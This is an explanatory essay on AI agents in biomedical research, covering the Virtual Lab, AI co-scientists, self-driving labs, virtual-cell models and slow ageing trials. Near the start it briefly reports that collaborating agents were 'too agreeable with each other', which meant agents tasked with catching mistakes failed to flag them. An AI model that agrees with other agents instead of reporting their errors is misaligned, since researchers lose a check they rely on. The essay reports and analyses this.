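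People contributed about 1 per cent of the content that the Virtual Lab generated, according to a commentary, *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. This figure understates the human role, because people chose the problem and did all the experiments, which add little text to a transcript. John Pak, who led the work at Biohub, told The Stanford Daily that the agents didn't know what equipment his laboratory had, so its scientists had to pick out the useful recommendations. Kyle Swanson, the doctoral student who co-led the project, said the agents were "too agreeable with each other", which is a problem when one of them is supposed to catch the others' mistakes.

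Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, makes agents compete. A scientist states a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise them, and a ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs. The system revises the winning hypotheses and repeats the process. In one test, it suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human specialists chose which suggestions to pursue, and some of the drugs inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish.

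*From Prompt to Drug*, a review by scientists at the drug companies Insilico Medicine and Eli Lilly, mentions the use of AI research assistants to repurpose epigenetic drugs to treat fibrosis, or scarring. Epigenetic drugs change how active genes are without altering the DNA. The co-scientist suggested three drug targets for liver fibrosis, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. This is better evidence than an expert's opinion that a hypothesis sounds plausible, but many drugs that work in a dish fail in patients.

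Robin, from the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse, also used laboratory results to decide what to try next. Its task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss in older people. Agents that read the literature suggested helping certain cells at the back of the eye clear debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cells, and another agent analysed the data. Robin then proposed a second set of drugs and settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. Ripasudil helped the cells clear debris in the dish, but only a clinical trial could show whether it protects sight. *Nature* published papers on both Robin and the AI co-scientist in May 2026.

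Biomni, another Stanford project, is a general-purpose assistant that takes a biologist's task in ordinary language, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and carries out multi-step analyses. In *Biomni*, Huang, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also had it plan a routine cloning experiment, in which a chosen piece of DNA is inserted into a carrier that cells can copy. A person followed the plan at the bench, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA was correct. *Science* published the work in July 2026. According to a summary by epocrates, *Stanford open-source AI agent runs biomedical lab research* (2026), Biomni reached expert-level accuracy on defined tasks. These tasks have known answers, so they test skill well but give little evidence of whether the agent can discover anything.

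### Explaining data that people had collected

Other systems start from existing measurements. *OpenScientist* (2026), a preprint from March, describes an open-source agent that investigates questions set by scientists. Domain experts judged its findings in four clinical case studies. One analysed biological markers of Alzheimer's disease in a group of people living in the community. The researchers specified this analysis in advance, which stops anyone from trying many analyses and reporting only the one that worked. Experts can tell whether a finding is new and sensible, but researchers usually need new data to learn whether it is true.

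In October 2026 OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a nonprofit institute, described a much larger effort. PerturbAI had used CRISPR to disrupt thousands of genes in the brains of mice and measured the effects in about 8 million cells. It had released the data as an atlas in March, and found that disrupting the same gene can have very different effects in different cell types (PerturbAI, 2026). Explaining so many effects one by one would be a huge job for a small team.

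IT之家's *OpenAI 联手 PerturbAI* reports that the companies divided this job among nearly 2,000 agents running GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. Each agent took one disrupted gene, examined how cells had responded and searched the literature for an explanation. The researchers combined the agents' reports into a "reasoning atlas" that links genes, cell responses and earlier findings.

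The agents rediscovered some results that human analysts had found and suggested new leads. One concerns DCTN1, a gene associated with Perry syndrome, a rare brain disease with symptoms like those of Parkinson's. Disrupting it increased the activity of genes that make cholesterol, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*. The agents connected this with earlier research in which cells that could not move cholesterol around properly made more of it. Faulty cholesterol transport may therefore contribute to the loss of brain cells. The agents also noticed that disrupting Tsc1 had different effects from disrupting Tsc2 in some neurons of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement, although the two genes work together. Nobody has yet tested either lead in a new experiment.

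To compare a large team of agents with a single agent, the researchers showed biologists 20 pairs of reports without revealing which was which. The biologists preferred the team's report in 75 per cent of their judgments and the single agent's in 16.7 per cent, and called the rest ties, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 联合研究机构部署数千个 AI 智能体* (2026). In the largest test, the team cited more than 700 references and the single agent cited 11. This is good evidence that dividing up the reading makes reports more thorough, but weaker evidence that their explanations are correct, because readers may prefer a well-referenced report even if its main idea is wrong. The test also did not include a human team for comparison, and the preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

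### The enzyme system that Anthropic credited to Claude

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from its molecular biology laboratory, and within days people were disputing who had made it. The company had asked its Claude model to search a database of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for the enzyme and narrowed these to 20 that deserved a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

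One agent noticed an odd arrangement in viruses that infect bacteria, a row of short, repeated pieces of DNA next to the genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptase. The repeats resemble those of CRISPR, so the company suggested that ART might also have uses in gene therapy. It said its scientists had only given the initial instructions and done the laboratory experiments, while the agents decided which leads to pursue.

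Several outside scientists found the result interesting but preliminary. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called it "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results do not demonstrate gene editing or explain what is happening, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but its natural function is unknown.

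Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their work, but they had used Claude for the past three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre told The Irish Times he was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions of the model (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

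Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. It acknowledged that other researchers had already identified the reverse transcriptase, and said Claude's contribution was to notice the repeats and the protein that accompany it. Mestre said his group had noticed both more than a year earlier. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

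If both accounts are accurate, Claude's agents independently found in less than a day something that specialists had considered worth years of study. Anthropic would only have been the first to publish it, but the search would still be impressive. If Mestre's findings did reach the model, the agents may have recognised a pattern that a person had already described to them. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, and The Irish Times reports that Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. An independent auditor could search the training data for Mestre's material, and other researchers could give the same database and instructions to another company's model. If that model picked out the same repeats, that would suggest the DNA data contained enough clues to find them.

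The dispute also points to a practical problem with the wider proposal. Scientists will be reluctant to discuss unpublished work with an AI model if they suspect its developer will compete with them, and agents without access to that work will waste time repeating it.

### How much time the agents saved

The groups behind these systems usually measured how long the agents took and estimated how long people would have taken. No human team did the same task alongside the agents in any of the comparisons below. Zou himself estimated the human time for the Virtual Biotech, according to Moise (2026) in *Stanford a creat o „companie” cu 37.000 de angajați*.

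| Task | Agents' time | Human time | Source of the human figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cataloguing about 50,000 clinical trials | Under a week | Years | Zou's estimate |
| Designing 92 nanobodies | A few days | Several weeks or months | Comparison given in The Stanford Daily |
| Interpreting the mouse brain atlas | 32 minutes | Months to a year | Estimate by the companies and their partners |
| Searching for unusual enzymes | 21 hours | Weeks to months | Anthropic's estimate |
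| Explaining how a type of DNA spreads among bacteria | 2 days | About ten years | Time a human team actually spent |

The people making the estimates often had a reason to prefer large ones. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, and The Next Web's *The Stanford professor behind an FDA-cleared cardiac AI wants $1 billion* reports, from a single source, that Zou is raising money for a new AI company. That doesn't make the estimates wrong. If a person needs half an hour for each record that an agent handles in three minutes, reading 37,075 records would take about 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work. Zou's "years" is therefore reasonable for one person, though a team of 20 could finish in about six months.

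The estimate for the mouse brain atlas has a similar weakness. It assumes that people would analyse the disrupted genes one after another and look up the literature for each. A human team would more likely divide the work, or study only the few dozen genes with the most surprising effects. The team would miss some of what the agents found, but it could find a promising experiment in less than a year.

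The last comparison in the table is the only one that uses time people really spent, but it is misleading in a different way. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London spent about ten years studying how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and found that these pieces can use the tails of different viruses to enter new hosts. Before publishing, they put the question to Google's AI co-scientist, which ranked the same explanation first after two days. But the ten years included the experiments that proved the explanation, while the two days produced only a hypothesis. The system could also draw on an earlier paper by the group that contained part of the answer. Penadés still thought that having the hypothesis at the start would have saved his team years of work.

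All these comparisons cover only one part of a project. menow.fr's *Des milliers d’agents IA analysent des cellules de cerveau de souris* points out that the 32 minutes for the mouse atlas exclude both the experiments that produced the data and the experiments still needed to test the hypotheses. PerturbAI took months to make the atlas. If it took six months and people would have needed another six to interpret it, the agents only halved the total time needed to produce a list of hypotheses, even though they did their own part thousands of times faster. Testing the hypotheses would add more time in either case.

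Estimates of how long people would have taken can also understate the agents' value. *Biomni* argues in its introduction that much biomedical data goes unused because there are too few experts to analyse it. Without the agents, perhaps nobody would have read all those trial records or looked for an explanation for every gene in the atlas. When agents do work that would otherwise not happen, researchers can finish more projects, even if each important one still takes as long as before.

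The agents have mostly produced hypotheses and analyses of existing data. Scientists have tested some of their suggestions, mainly with purified molecules, cells or small pieces of tissue, but few, if any, in animals or patients. The groups also tend to publicise their best examples, so nobody knows what share of the agents' ideas experiments would confirm. If one in three is right, a laboratory can test them all, but if only one in a thousand is right, producing them faster mostly adds to the backlog of untested ideas. Zou's group plans to test more of the Virtual Biotech's targets in the laboratory, which should give a first estimate of that share.

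## Laboratory experiments and how well they predict human biology

Even a simple laboratory test of an agent's idea usually takes weeks, and much of that time passes while cells or animals grow.

### One cycle of experiments

Suppose an agent suggests that switching off a gene would help human cells clear a toxic protein. To test this, scientists design the experiment, order materials, build a piece of DNA that disables the gene, put it into cells, grow the cells, measure the protein, and analyse the results. The table gives rough times for such work.

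| Step | Typical time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Days to weeks | AI |
| Order DNA and chemicals | Days to weeks | Faster suppliers, or ordering earlier |
| Build the DNA | Up to a week | Robots, faster-growing bacteria |
| Grow the cells | Days to weeks | Very little |
| Treat and measure | Hours to days in cells, weeks to months in mice | Robots for the handling, but not for the waiting |
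| Analyse | Days to weeks | AI |

AI can cut design and analysis to hours. It can also order materials for several possible next steps before the results arrive, which avoids waiting for deliveries. Robots help most with building the DNA. According to McCarty, this cloning has several steps that each take between a few hours and a day. A person who finishes a step in the evening starts the next one in the morning, but a robot can continue overnight.

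Growth is much harder to speed up. After editing a gene, scientists often pick out one correctly edited cell and grow a whole population from it. Reaching a million cells takes 20 doublings. *E. coli*, the bacterium that most laboratories use to copy DNA, doubles every 20 minutes in ideal conditions and could reach that number in under seven hours. Human cells that double once a day need nearly three weeks. Scientists can sometimes avoid the wait, for example by measuring a mixed population of edited cells instead of a pure one.

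Mouse experiments take longer still. Pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the young take another six to eight to mature, so each generation takes about ten weeks. Breeding animals with two altered genes often takes two or three generations. The experiment itself then adds a few weeks for a fast-growing tumour, or two to three years if it measures lifespan.

### A self-driving laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the results to choose the next one. OpenAI built one with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that runs a cloud laboratory in Boston. A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that users control over the internet. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 model used the self-driving laboratory to look for a cheaper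 way of making proteins.

The method, cell-free protein synthesis, makes proteins without living cells. Scientists break open bacteria, collect the molecular machinery inside, and add DNA for the protein they want, along with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The best mixture is hard to predict because the ingredients affect one another. The task suits robots well because each reaction takes about 20 hours and produces a protein that glows green, so a machine can measure the yield from the brightness.

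GPT-5 designed experiments on plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 recipes in four wells apiece and had other wells for calibration. A program rejected any design that the robots could not carry out, such as one that used an ingredient not in stock. Each of Ginkgo's carts held one instrument and a robotic arm, and a track carried the plates between carts. The machines mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates, measured the glow and sent the data to GPT-5. GPT-5 then looked for patterns, wrote notes on its hypotheses and designed the next round.

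GPT-5 designed 480 plates with 29,527 recipes over six rounds in six months. The whole project used about 580 plates and 36,000 recipes. The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27 per cent higher.

GPT-5's contribution to this improvement is hard to isolate. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, but people also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract at about the same time. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with a conventional optimisation program given the same number of plates, and they took the 698 dollar figure from another laboratory's published results rather than repeating that recipe. The new recipes may not suit other proteins. When the team tried one recipe on 12 other proteins,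 a standard test detected only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

People still did much of the work. They wrote the robots' protocols, prepared the bacterial extract, loaded and unloaded supplies, and bought the extra ingredients that GPT-5 suggested. When repeated measurements of the same recipe varied too much, they tested stock solutions by hand and changed several that the machines were dispensing inaccurately. They also did the final tests in tubes. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the system needed human oversight to improve the protocols and handle the reagents.

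Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, the volumes exceeded the limit, and in the other, a bug in GPT-5's unit conversion left every well with nothing but two sugars. The number was low partly because designs had to pass automatic checks. The team expected some to fail, so it had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed.

Even in this highly automated laboratory, the last three rounds took about 20 days each, although a reaction took only 20 hours. Each round involved dozens of plates, and the machines were sometimes busy with other work. Better organisation could probably save much of the time not spent on reactions.

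Robots struggle most with unexpected faults. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, which built Robin, about a project of his that failed because a chemical leaked from a rubber gasket and interfered with a reaction. Finding the cause took six months. Rodriques writes that a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there to catch such a problem. A robot that takes only preprogrammed measurements would record the failure as evidence against the hypothesis.

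### Making experiments faster and data better

McCarty argues that cell biology needs faster experiments and better measurements more than cleverer analysis. He does not think either depends on AI, though AI would probably help. Better data would also make better AI models possible. He favours small improvements to widely used methods. The United States has more than 500,000 life scientists, so even a 10 per cent faster way to copy DNA or edit genes could save millions of hours a year.

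One of his proposals is to replace *E. coli* with *Vibrio natriegens*, a faster-growing bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes. Scientists could also shrink the genome of *E. coli* or breed the bacterium to grow faster, and he estimates that doubling its growth rate would take a day or two off many experiments. Faster bacteria would speed up cloning, but they wouldn't shorten the weeks that human cells or mice need afterwards.

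He would also like DNA to be a hundred times cheaper. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about 20 dollars in 2000 to about 10 cents, but it has not fallen since 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs a gene of 3,000 letters, which costs about 300 dollars. At 3 dollars per gene, a laboratory could test a hundred designs for the same 300 dollars.

McCarty's other proposals concern measurement. Most methods destroy the cell, so researchers get a single snapshot and have to guess how the cell reached that state. Live-seq, a newer technique, draws a tiny amount of fluid from a cell and can show which genes were active at that moment without killing it. McCarty also wants scientists to collect more data specifically to train models. Cultivarium, a nonprofit, does this for microbes that are hard to grow, and its model predicts with 92 per cent accuracy whether a microbe tolerates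 oxygen.

### If thousands of agents ordered experiments

In its last three rounds, the Ginkgo campaign ran 238 plates in about two months, or four a day. If 1,000 agents each ordered one such plate a day, they would need about 250 times that rate. If each agent designed and ordered a plate every hour, around the clock, they would need 6,000 times that rate. The Ginkgo laboratory was also doing other work, so these figures compare the agents' demand with one campaign, not with the laboratory's full capacity.

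Slow experiments also take up space. The number in progress is the number started each day multiplied by the days each one lasts. If a thousand protein-synthesis plates were started each day, only about 830 would be in the incubators at once. At the same rate, two-week experiments on human cells would fill 14,000 places, and the cells would need fresh nutrients every few days. If each agent started one three-month study of 40 mice every month, the laboratories would house 120,000 mice in 24,000 cages of five.

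Materials could easily cost more than the agents. An agent that ordered one 300-dollar gene a day would spend about 110,000 dollars a year on DNA, while writing nonstop for a year would cost about 76,000 dollars at Claude Opus 4.7 prices. Laboratories could expand, since robots and incubators are ordinary manufactured goods, but for years the agents would probably have far more ideas than anyone could test. They would have to choose which ideas to pursue, often guided only by a cheap test whose results may not match what happens in people.

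### Why more candidates do not repair a poor test

Even the Ginkgo campaign had this problem. The robots searched for good recipes in shallow wells, but the record was for tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six best recipes that Smith and colleagues list, the one with the highest yield in the wells came fifth in the tubes. The measurements vary too much for the exact order to mean much, but the result shows how a fast test can favour the wrong candidates, and cells in a dish differ from a patient far more than a well differs from a tube.

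*When Quality Beats Quantity* puts the problem in mathematical terms. In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a score in the laboratory test, Y, and a usefulness in patients, R. Across all candidates, the two have a correlation ρ, which measures the test's predictive validity. If ρ is 1, the test ranks the candidates perfectly. If it is 0, the company might as well choose at random. The company develops the candidates whose score reaches a threshold y, and those whose usefulness reaches a threshold r succeed. The share of chosen candidates that succeed is therefore:

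P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) ÷ P(Y ≥ y)

Testing more candidates lets the company set a higher threshold. If it wants one drug and tests 1,000 candidates, it can choose the one with the highest score. The table below uses the formula to calculate the chance that a chosen candidate works in patients, assuming that 1 in 100 candidates would work and that both scores follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation with results in patients | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 100,000 |
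|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 5.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% | 46% |

With the worst test, testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the chance of success only from 2.3 to 3.0 per cent. Improving the correlation from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the chance without any extra candidates. At a correlation of 0.4, a gain of 0.1 raises the chance slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates, but less than testing a hundred times as many. Extra candidates add little when the test is poor because a very high score mostly reflects something irrelevant to patients, such as a chemical's ability to kill cells that have adapted to life in plastic dishes. Testing more candidates finds ones with more of that quality.

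Several mediocre tests are a poor substitute for one good test. In another of Scannell and Bosley's examples, a tenth of the candidates would succeed and each test passes the top tenth. A company using one test that has a correlation of 0.9 with results in patients screens 14 candidates for each success it finds. With three tests in a row at 0.6, it screens 70, because the tests reject many good candidates. A second test can make decisions worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients.

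In the model, testing a hundred times as many candidates doubles the success rate in the bottom row of the table, so large numbers of agents would be most valuable once good tests exist. *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programmes, gives a more favourable example. With a budget for making 200 molecules, a simulated programme succeeded 7 per cent of the time if it made them without scoring others first, and 73 per cent if it scored 20 on a computer for each one it made. However, the simulation was designed so that the scores were informative.

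Some historical evidence supports the model. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues compare two periods of antibiotic research in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in infected animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about 10 million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins and found less. A better test can also make a line of research practical. Work on drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly was impractical until scientists found a way to make the virus's genetic material copy itself reliably in cultured cells.

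However, researchers usually cannot measure ρ, because companies never give the rejected candidates to patients and so never learn which would have worked. Scannell and colleagues add that confidently distinguishing a correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 would take hundreds of samples. The model therefore shows that small differences in validity could explain much of the decline in drug research, but not how much of it they did explain.

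Published research may also be a poor guide. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that other laboratories cannot reproduce 75 to 90 per cent of preclinical results from high-profile journals. Even if the true figure were half that, AI agents that accept what they read would base many hypotheses on false results.

Companies can partly avoid the problem by choosing diseases for which they have better evidence. Drug Target Review, a trade publication, reports that Vertex and Regeneron favour diseases with strong human genetic evidence. If people born with a faulty copy of a gene rarely get a disease, this provides evidence similar to a trial of a drug that blocks the gene. Agents could search genetic records for such cases without waiting for a laboratory.

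### Simulated cells

Many biologists hope to replace some experiments with a "virtual cell", a computer model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change. Current versions mostly predict which genes become more or less active after scientists disrupt a gene or add a drug. If these models were accurate, an AI agent could simulate a million experiments and have a lab run only the best few. For now, very simple calculations often predict the results as well as the models do.

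Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven models on data from leukaemia cells in which scientists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. They trained the models on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the remaining pairs. A formula that just adds the effects of the two single genes was more accurate than every model. The formula cannot identify pairs whose joint effect differs from that sum, which are often the ones biologists care about most, but the models were no better at finding those pairs than a rule that always predicts no change.

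The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, but newer tests give similar results. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six models and three simple baselines on cells, genes and drugs that were not in their training data. On blood cells from new donors, the predictions of all nine had a correlation above 0.9 with the measured changes, but only about 35 per cent of the 50 genes they predicted would change most were among the 50 that did. For new pairs of genes, the overlap was below 20 per cent, even when the training data had included both genes. With new drugs, two of the methods got the direction of change right about 81 per cent of the time but predicted changes less than a third as large as the real ones.

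A model's predictions can correlate highly with the measured results despite such errors, because many disturbances provoke a similar general response, and the model can learn that response without learning what is special about each disturbance. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as three leading models across ten datasets. A scientist looking for a drug target needs to know the specific effects, since nearly any disturbance produces the general ones.

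Researchers disagree about how to score these models. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, says that several recent comparisons use measures on which the large models do better, and it considers the question still open. Competitions have not settled the question. *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, an account of one contest by an entrant, nathanlapierre731428, says the second and third places seem to have gone to fairly simple models that worked on averaged data. The winner combined such data with scFoundation, one of the large models that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested.

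Better training data would probably help. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on millions of undisturbed cells added little, whereas a simple model trained on experiments in another type of cell consistently beat all the others. This supports McCarty's emphasis on data, but the data are far from complete. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and therefore about 200 million pairs of genes, and the leukaemia data covered 124 of those pairs in one type of cell. Pooling data from different laboratories can also make predictions worse. When Mao and colleagues added one older dataset to the training material, predictions for a separate study improved on all six of their measures, but adding another dataset from the same source made all six worse. Robots that repeat one protocol thousands of times could produce more consistent data, and that may be a better use of an automated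 laboratory than testing each agent's top hypothesis.

Even a perfect simulation of cultured cells would predict patients' responses no better than the cells themselves do. If a drug kills cultured cancer cells but doesn't help patients, an accurate simulation of those cells would also make the drug look promising. Simulations could make testing far cheaper, but to make the tests better at predicting results in people, researchers need data that reflect human disease more closely.

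### Human tissue in place of animals

Tissue grown from human cells may provide some of those data. Organoids are small clumps of tissue, grown from stem cells, that imitate part of an organ. In an organ-on-a-chip, human cells line tiny channels while fluid flows past them, much as blood would. Both avoid the differences between mice and people. In December 2022, US law stopped requiring animal tests before human trials, so a company can now submit results from such tissue or from computer models to the FDA instead, though the agency still has to find them convincing.

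Some organoids, including some kinds of brain tissue, take months to mature. Most lack blood vessels and immune cells, and a single organ in a dish cannot show how a drug affects the rest of the body. Organoids are most likely to replace animals in testing narrow questions, such as whether a drug poisons the liver.

Researchers can check a tissue model by testing drugs whose effects in patients they already know, and agents could help choose the drugs. The catalogue of clinical trials that the Virtual Biotech assembled would provide data on many of those effects. But every drug in the catalogue had passed earlier tests in cells or animals, so the check would not show how well the model predicts the effects of the kinds of drugs that companies reject before trials.

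Organoids have a further limitation in studies of ageing because researchers often make them from adult cells returned to a stem-cell state, which erases many of the chemical marks of age. The resulting tissue usually resembles that of a fetus, even if the cells came from an 80-year-old.

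## Why ageing is slow to study

Treatments for ageing are slow to test because ageing takes two to three years in a mouse and decades in a person, whereas the effect of an antibiotic can be clear within days. Researchers also disagree about what a treatment for ageing would have to achieve.

### What would count as treating ageing

The simplest goal of ageing research is longer life. Doctors may care more about health, so they would want a treatment that makes cancer, heart disease and dementia all start later, even if nobody lives longer. Many laboratories aim to reverse measurable damage, such as stiff arteries or altered chemical marks on DNA. A treatment that achieves one of these goals does not always achieve the others.

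A drug can lengthen life without slowing ageing. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) notes that about 80 per cent of the mice in the main US testing programme die of cancer. A drug that only held back tumours would make these mice live longer while their muscles, kidneys and memory declined as usual. Longer life can also bring more disease. A speaker at a Foresight Institute talk said that more people on the diabetes drug metformin stay alive and get Alzheimer's.

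A treatment can lengthen life while making some health measurements worse. *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* (Miller, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) reports that young mice given the drug rapamycin for a month became worse at clearing sugar from their blood, a warning sign of diabetes in people. Yet rapamycin has lengthened the lives of mice more than any other single drug in the US programme. An AI agent that judged drugs by blood sugar alone would have rejected rapamycin.

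### Testing lifespan in mice

The Interventions Testing Program, which the US National Institute on Aging supports, tests whether compounds change the lifespan of mice. Each year it asks the public to suggest compounds, and three laboratories, in Maine, Michigan and Texas, mix the chosen ones into the food of male and female mice. The mice are genetically varied so that the result doesn't depend on the traits of one inbred strain. The laboratories use enough mice to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent change in lifespan, even if one laboratory produces no data that year. The programme publishes every result, including the failures.

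Rapamycin, which transplant patients take to prevent organ rejection, is the Interventions Testing Program's greatest success. The first test in mice began in 2006, and the results were published in 2009. Miller and colleagues later compared three doses, starting when the mice were nine months old.

| Rapamycin in food (parts per million) | Median lifespan, males | Median lifespan, females | Age by which 90% had died, males | Age by which 90% had died, females |
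|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 807 days | 896 days | 1,094 days | 1,159 days |
| 4.7 | 834 | 1,043 | 1,162 | 1,218 |
| 14 | 909 | 1,086 | 1,180 | 1,285 |
| 42 | 992 | 1,132 | 1,185 | 1,282 |

At the highest dose, median lifespan rose by 23 per cent in males and 26 per cent in females. The age by which 90 per cent had died rose by only 8 per cent in males and 11 per cent in females, so the drug delayed typical deaths more than it extended the longest lives.

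Rapamycin probably does more than prevent cancer. Austad and colleagues describe a study in which scientists killed treated mice at 22 months, before most would have died, and examined their organs. Nine of ten kinds of age-related change were less common than in untreated mice, and the difference was statistically significant for five, including changes in the heart, liver and tendons. The drug also works when mice first receive it at about 20 months, well past the middle of their lives. Many researchers had expected such late treatment to achieve little because they thought of ageing as damage that builds up throughout life.

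Most compounds do worse. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that about a quarter of the 62 drugs the programme had tested had positive effects. Austad and colleagues count 14 successful drugs or combinations, nine of which worked only in males. *End-of-life pathology in UM-HET3 mice treated with 16 α‑hydroxyestradiol or late‑start canagliflozin* found that canagliflozin started at 16 months lengthened males' lives by about 15 per cent but shortened females' lives by 6 per cent.

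Even a treatment that lengthens life in one study can fail to do so in another. *Astaxanthin and meclizine extend lifespan in UM-HET3 male mice* (Harrison, Strong and colleagues, 2023) reported that astaxanthin, a red pigment found in salmon, lengthened males' lives by 12 per cent. It had no benefit in a June 2026 paper that tested different doses and starting ages. None of the eleven treatments in that paper lengthened life, according to Fight Aging!'s *The Interventions Testing Program Shows that Another Eleven Compounds Do Not Slow*. One was alpha-ketoglutarate, which had looked promising in earlier mouse studies but had already failed in a human trial. People propose compounds to the programme because of encouraging earlier evidence, so its many failures suggest that such evidence is a poor guide.

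Large numbers of AI agents would quickly propose more drugs than the programme could test, since it has tested only three or four a year. The 2014 study used 292 mice for each dose of rapamycin, as well as 580 untreated mice for comparison. If 1,000 agents each proposed one compound, testing each compound at one dose in the same way would take 292,000 treated mice. More laboratories could run these tests in parallel, but each test would still take about three years, so scientists could complete only three rounds in a decade if each round built on the results of the last.

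Rapamycin works in mice even when treatment starts late in life, which suggests a partial shortcut. Laboratories could keep a stock of old mice ready and begin treatment at 20 months. Nine-tenths of the untreated mice would be dead about 18 months later, which would halve the wait. However, scientists would miss any treatment that has to start earlier.

### The trial that has not started

People live about 30 times as long as mice, so nobody can run the same test on them. The nearest equivalent is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), which Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine has been trying to launch for more than a decade. The trial would enrol over 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions and last six years, according to AFAR, the foundation that manages the project (*The TAME Trial*, AFAR website).

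TAME would compare metformin with a placebo without waiting for every participant to die. *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin* (Keys, Hallas and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial's main measure as a combination of death, major heart disease and strokes, new cancers, and cognitive impairment. Each of these is fairly uncommon over six years, but together they provide enough events for the comparison. The combined measure has a weakness much like that of studies in cancer-prone mice. If metformin prevented only heart attacks, the total could still fall, so researchers would have to check that several diseases came later before concluding that the drug had slowed ageing.

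By 2019 Barzilai had persuaded the FDA to accept this design, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*. Metformin is a cheap generic drug, so no company stands to profit from a new use for it. Barzilai has not raised all the money for the trial, and in August 2026 AFAR was still appealing on its website for donors to launch it. MedPath gives an estimated cost of 45 to 70 million dollars, which is what a million AI agents writing nonstop at Claude Opus 4.7 prices would cost in about eight hours.

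Metformin may also be the wrong drug. Mice did not live longer when the Interventions Testing Program gave them metformin alone. Jiang, Gelfond and colleagues reanalysed the data in *The Gehan test identifies life-extending compounds overlooked by the log-rank test* (2024), using a test that gives more weight to early deaths, and counted metformin among the drugs that extend life. But this is weaker evidence, because they applied the test after the planned one had found no effect.

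Much of the enthusiasm came from medical records, which seemed to show that diabetics on metformin had 30 to 40 per cent less cancer. Keys and colleagues explain that many of these studies counted time incorrectly. Some, for example, treated the months before a patient started metformin as months on the drug. Patients had to survive those months to be counted in the metformin group, so the drug looked protective even if it did nothing. In a proper trial of 3,682 patients with breast cancer, metformin did not improve survival. Agents that search millions of records for promising drugs could easily repeat this mistake on a larger scale.

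Other researchers have chosen outcomes that take less time to measure. Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) describes VITAL-H, a planned trial with up to $38 million in US government funding. It would give 726 people in their 60s rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo for three years. The researchers would track biological markers and "intrinsic capacity", a World Health Organization measure that covers mobility, thinking, senses and vitality. How much such a trial can prove depends on whether the markers track ageing as researchers hope.

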